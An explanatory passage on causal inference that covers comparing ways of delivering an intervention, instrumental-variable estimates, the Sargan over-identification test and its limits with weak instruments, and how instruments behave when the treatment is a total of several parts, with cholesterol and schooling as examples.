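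A difference in results between two means would not show why the means matters. In the tutoring example, a trial would find a gap of 2 points between teachers' choices and the sign-up sheet, although neither has side effects. To find out why, researchers could compare similar pupils, such as those who had fallen behind. If some of these pupils received extra tutoring under each means, and each extra hour helped them equally under both, the gap would probably be due to who received the tutoring.

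Matching the average of X may not be enough either. One means could give every pupil an extra hour, and another could give half the pupils two hours and the rest none. If the second hour helped less than the first, the average scores would differ even if all the pupils were alike.

Equal outcomes do not prove that the means is irrelevant. A side effect may have cancelled out a difference in who responded, or the means may differ in effects that the trial did not measure. For example, a trial that recorded only electricity use at 19:00 would show no difference between delaying the dishwasher and washing by hand.

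The trial may also be too small to detect a difference between two means of carrying out the intervention. If that difference is half as large as the effect of either one compared with no treatment, detecting it takes about four times as many people per group as detecting the effect itself. The evidence on ezetimibe, for example, is compatible with the same benefit as statins for a given fall in LDL, but also with a much smaller benefit, so the apparent agreement between the drugs is weak.

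### Comparing several instruments

Researchers often have data on several means that changed X by different amounts. They may be able to use each one as an instrument, which is something that changes X, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome Y, and affects Y only through X. For each instrument, dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives an estimate of X's effect on Y. If X has the same effect on everyone and all the instruments are valid, the estimates should agree, apart from chance.

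The Sargan test, which the econometrician Denis Sargan proposed in 1958, checks whether they do. It is an over-identification test, meaning that it requires more instruments than are needed to estimate the effect. It cannot be used with one instrument and one treatment because there is nothing to compare.

Suppose a lottery for free training places raises enrolment by 50 percentage points, and randomly distributed travel vouchers raise it by 20. The table shows four invented cases. In all but the last, the course adds 2 units to the earnings of everyone who takes it.

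| Case | Estimate from lottery | Estimate from vouchers | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 1.0/0.5 = 2 | 0.4/0.2 = 2 | Yes |
| The vouchers also raise average earnings by 0.3, by helping people reach better jobs | 1.0/0.5 = 2 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | No |
| Both schemes give each recruit a laptop that adds 1 unit to earnings | 1.5/0.5 = 3 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | Yes |
| No side effects, but the vouchers attract people who gain 4 units from the course | 1.0/0.5 = 2 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | No |

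When the test rejects the hypothesis that the two estimates agree, it does not show whether either instrument is invalid, or which one. For example, the vouchers have a side effect in the second case but not in the last. Both estimates can also be wrong when they agree, as they are when every recruit gets a laptop.

Agreement between estimates is more convincing when the instruments work in very different ways, because they are then less likely to share side effects. For example, the nine gene variants that lower LDL all gave similar estimates, and it would take an unlikely coincidence for each to have a side effect in proportion to its effect on LDL. Agreement between two advertisements with the same wording in different newspapers would be much less informative.

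A test can miss even a large disagreement if the instruments are weak, meaning that they hardly shift X. *Lost in Aggregation* includes a simulation with two instruments and 1,000 observations per data set. The Sargan test worked well when both instruments were strong, but when one or both were weak, it rarely detected the disagreement at a strict threshold. The paper therefore recommends strong instruments and a lenient threshold, although a lenient threshold causes more false alarms.

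### What an instrument estimates when X is a total

*Lost in Aggregation* is mainly about treatments that combine several parts, such as years of education or calories eaten. Researchers usually measure only the total. In a linear model, the estimate from an instrument is:

Σⱼ βⱼδⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼδⱼ

Here βⱼ is the effect of part j on the outcome, αⱼ is its weight in the total, and δⱼ is how much the instrument changes part j. The numerator is the instrument's effect on the outcome, and the denominator is its effect on the total.

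In the cholesterol example, each point of LDL raises risk by 2 and each point of HDL lowers it by 1. An instrument that changes only LDL gives an estimate of 2 per point of total cholesterol, and one that changes only HDL gives −1. Each estimate is correct for a treatment that changes LDL and HDL in the same proportions as the instrument. For any other treatment, the true effect per point differs from the estimate by 3 times the difference between LDL's share of the change under the treatment and its share under the instrument.

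The estimate can be far larger than the effect of any part. Suppose an instrument raises LDL by 1 point and lowers HDL by 0.9. The total rises by 0.1 and the risk rises by 2.9, so the estimate is 29 per point of total. A doctor who used this figure to forecast the benefit of lowering LDL by one point would get a number 14.5 times too large.

As with Huang's averages, the estimate can be used to predict the effect of any policy if every part has the same effect per unit of the total. Otherwise, it generally works only for policies that change the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. *Lost in Aggregation* calls such a match unlikely unless somebody designs the policy to achieve it, which would require knowing how the instrument affects each part.

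In 1991, Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate how schooling affects wages. American pupils could leave school at a certain age, so those born at different times of year had to stay for different lengths of time. Quarter of birth therefore affected how much schooling some teenagers got at the end of their education. The estimate may be a good guide to the effect of raising the school-leaving age, but using it to forecast the benefit of an extra year of kindergarten would assume that both kinds of schooling raise wages equally.

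The usual data cannot show whether such a problem exists. *Lost in Aggregation* proves that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, a treatment with several parts can produce the same data as a single treatment whose instrument has a side effect. Standard corrections for side effects do not generally help, because the right correction depends on how the planned policy will change the parts.

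The Sargan test is only a partial check here as well. Two diets that change LDL and HDL in the same proportions will give the same estimate for total cholesterol, even though a third diet could have the opposite effect. Instruments may disagree because they affect different people, as with the two advertisements, or because they change different parts of the treatment within the same person. For cholesterol, a routine blood test that measures LDL and HDL separately can help distinguish these two explanations. For education, researchers would need to record which years or kinds of schooling each instrument changed, as well as the total.
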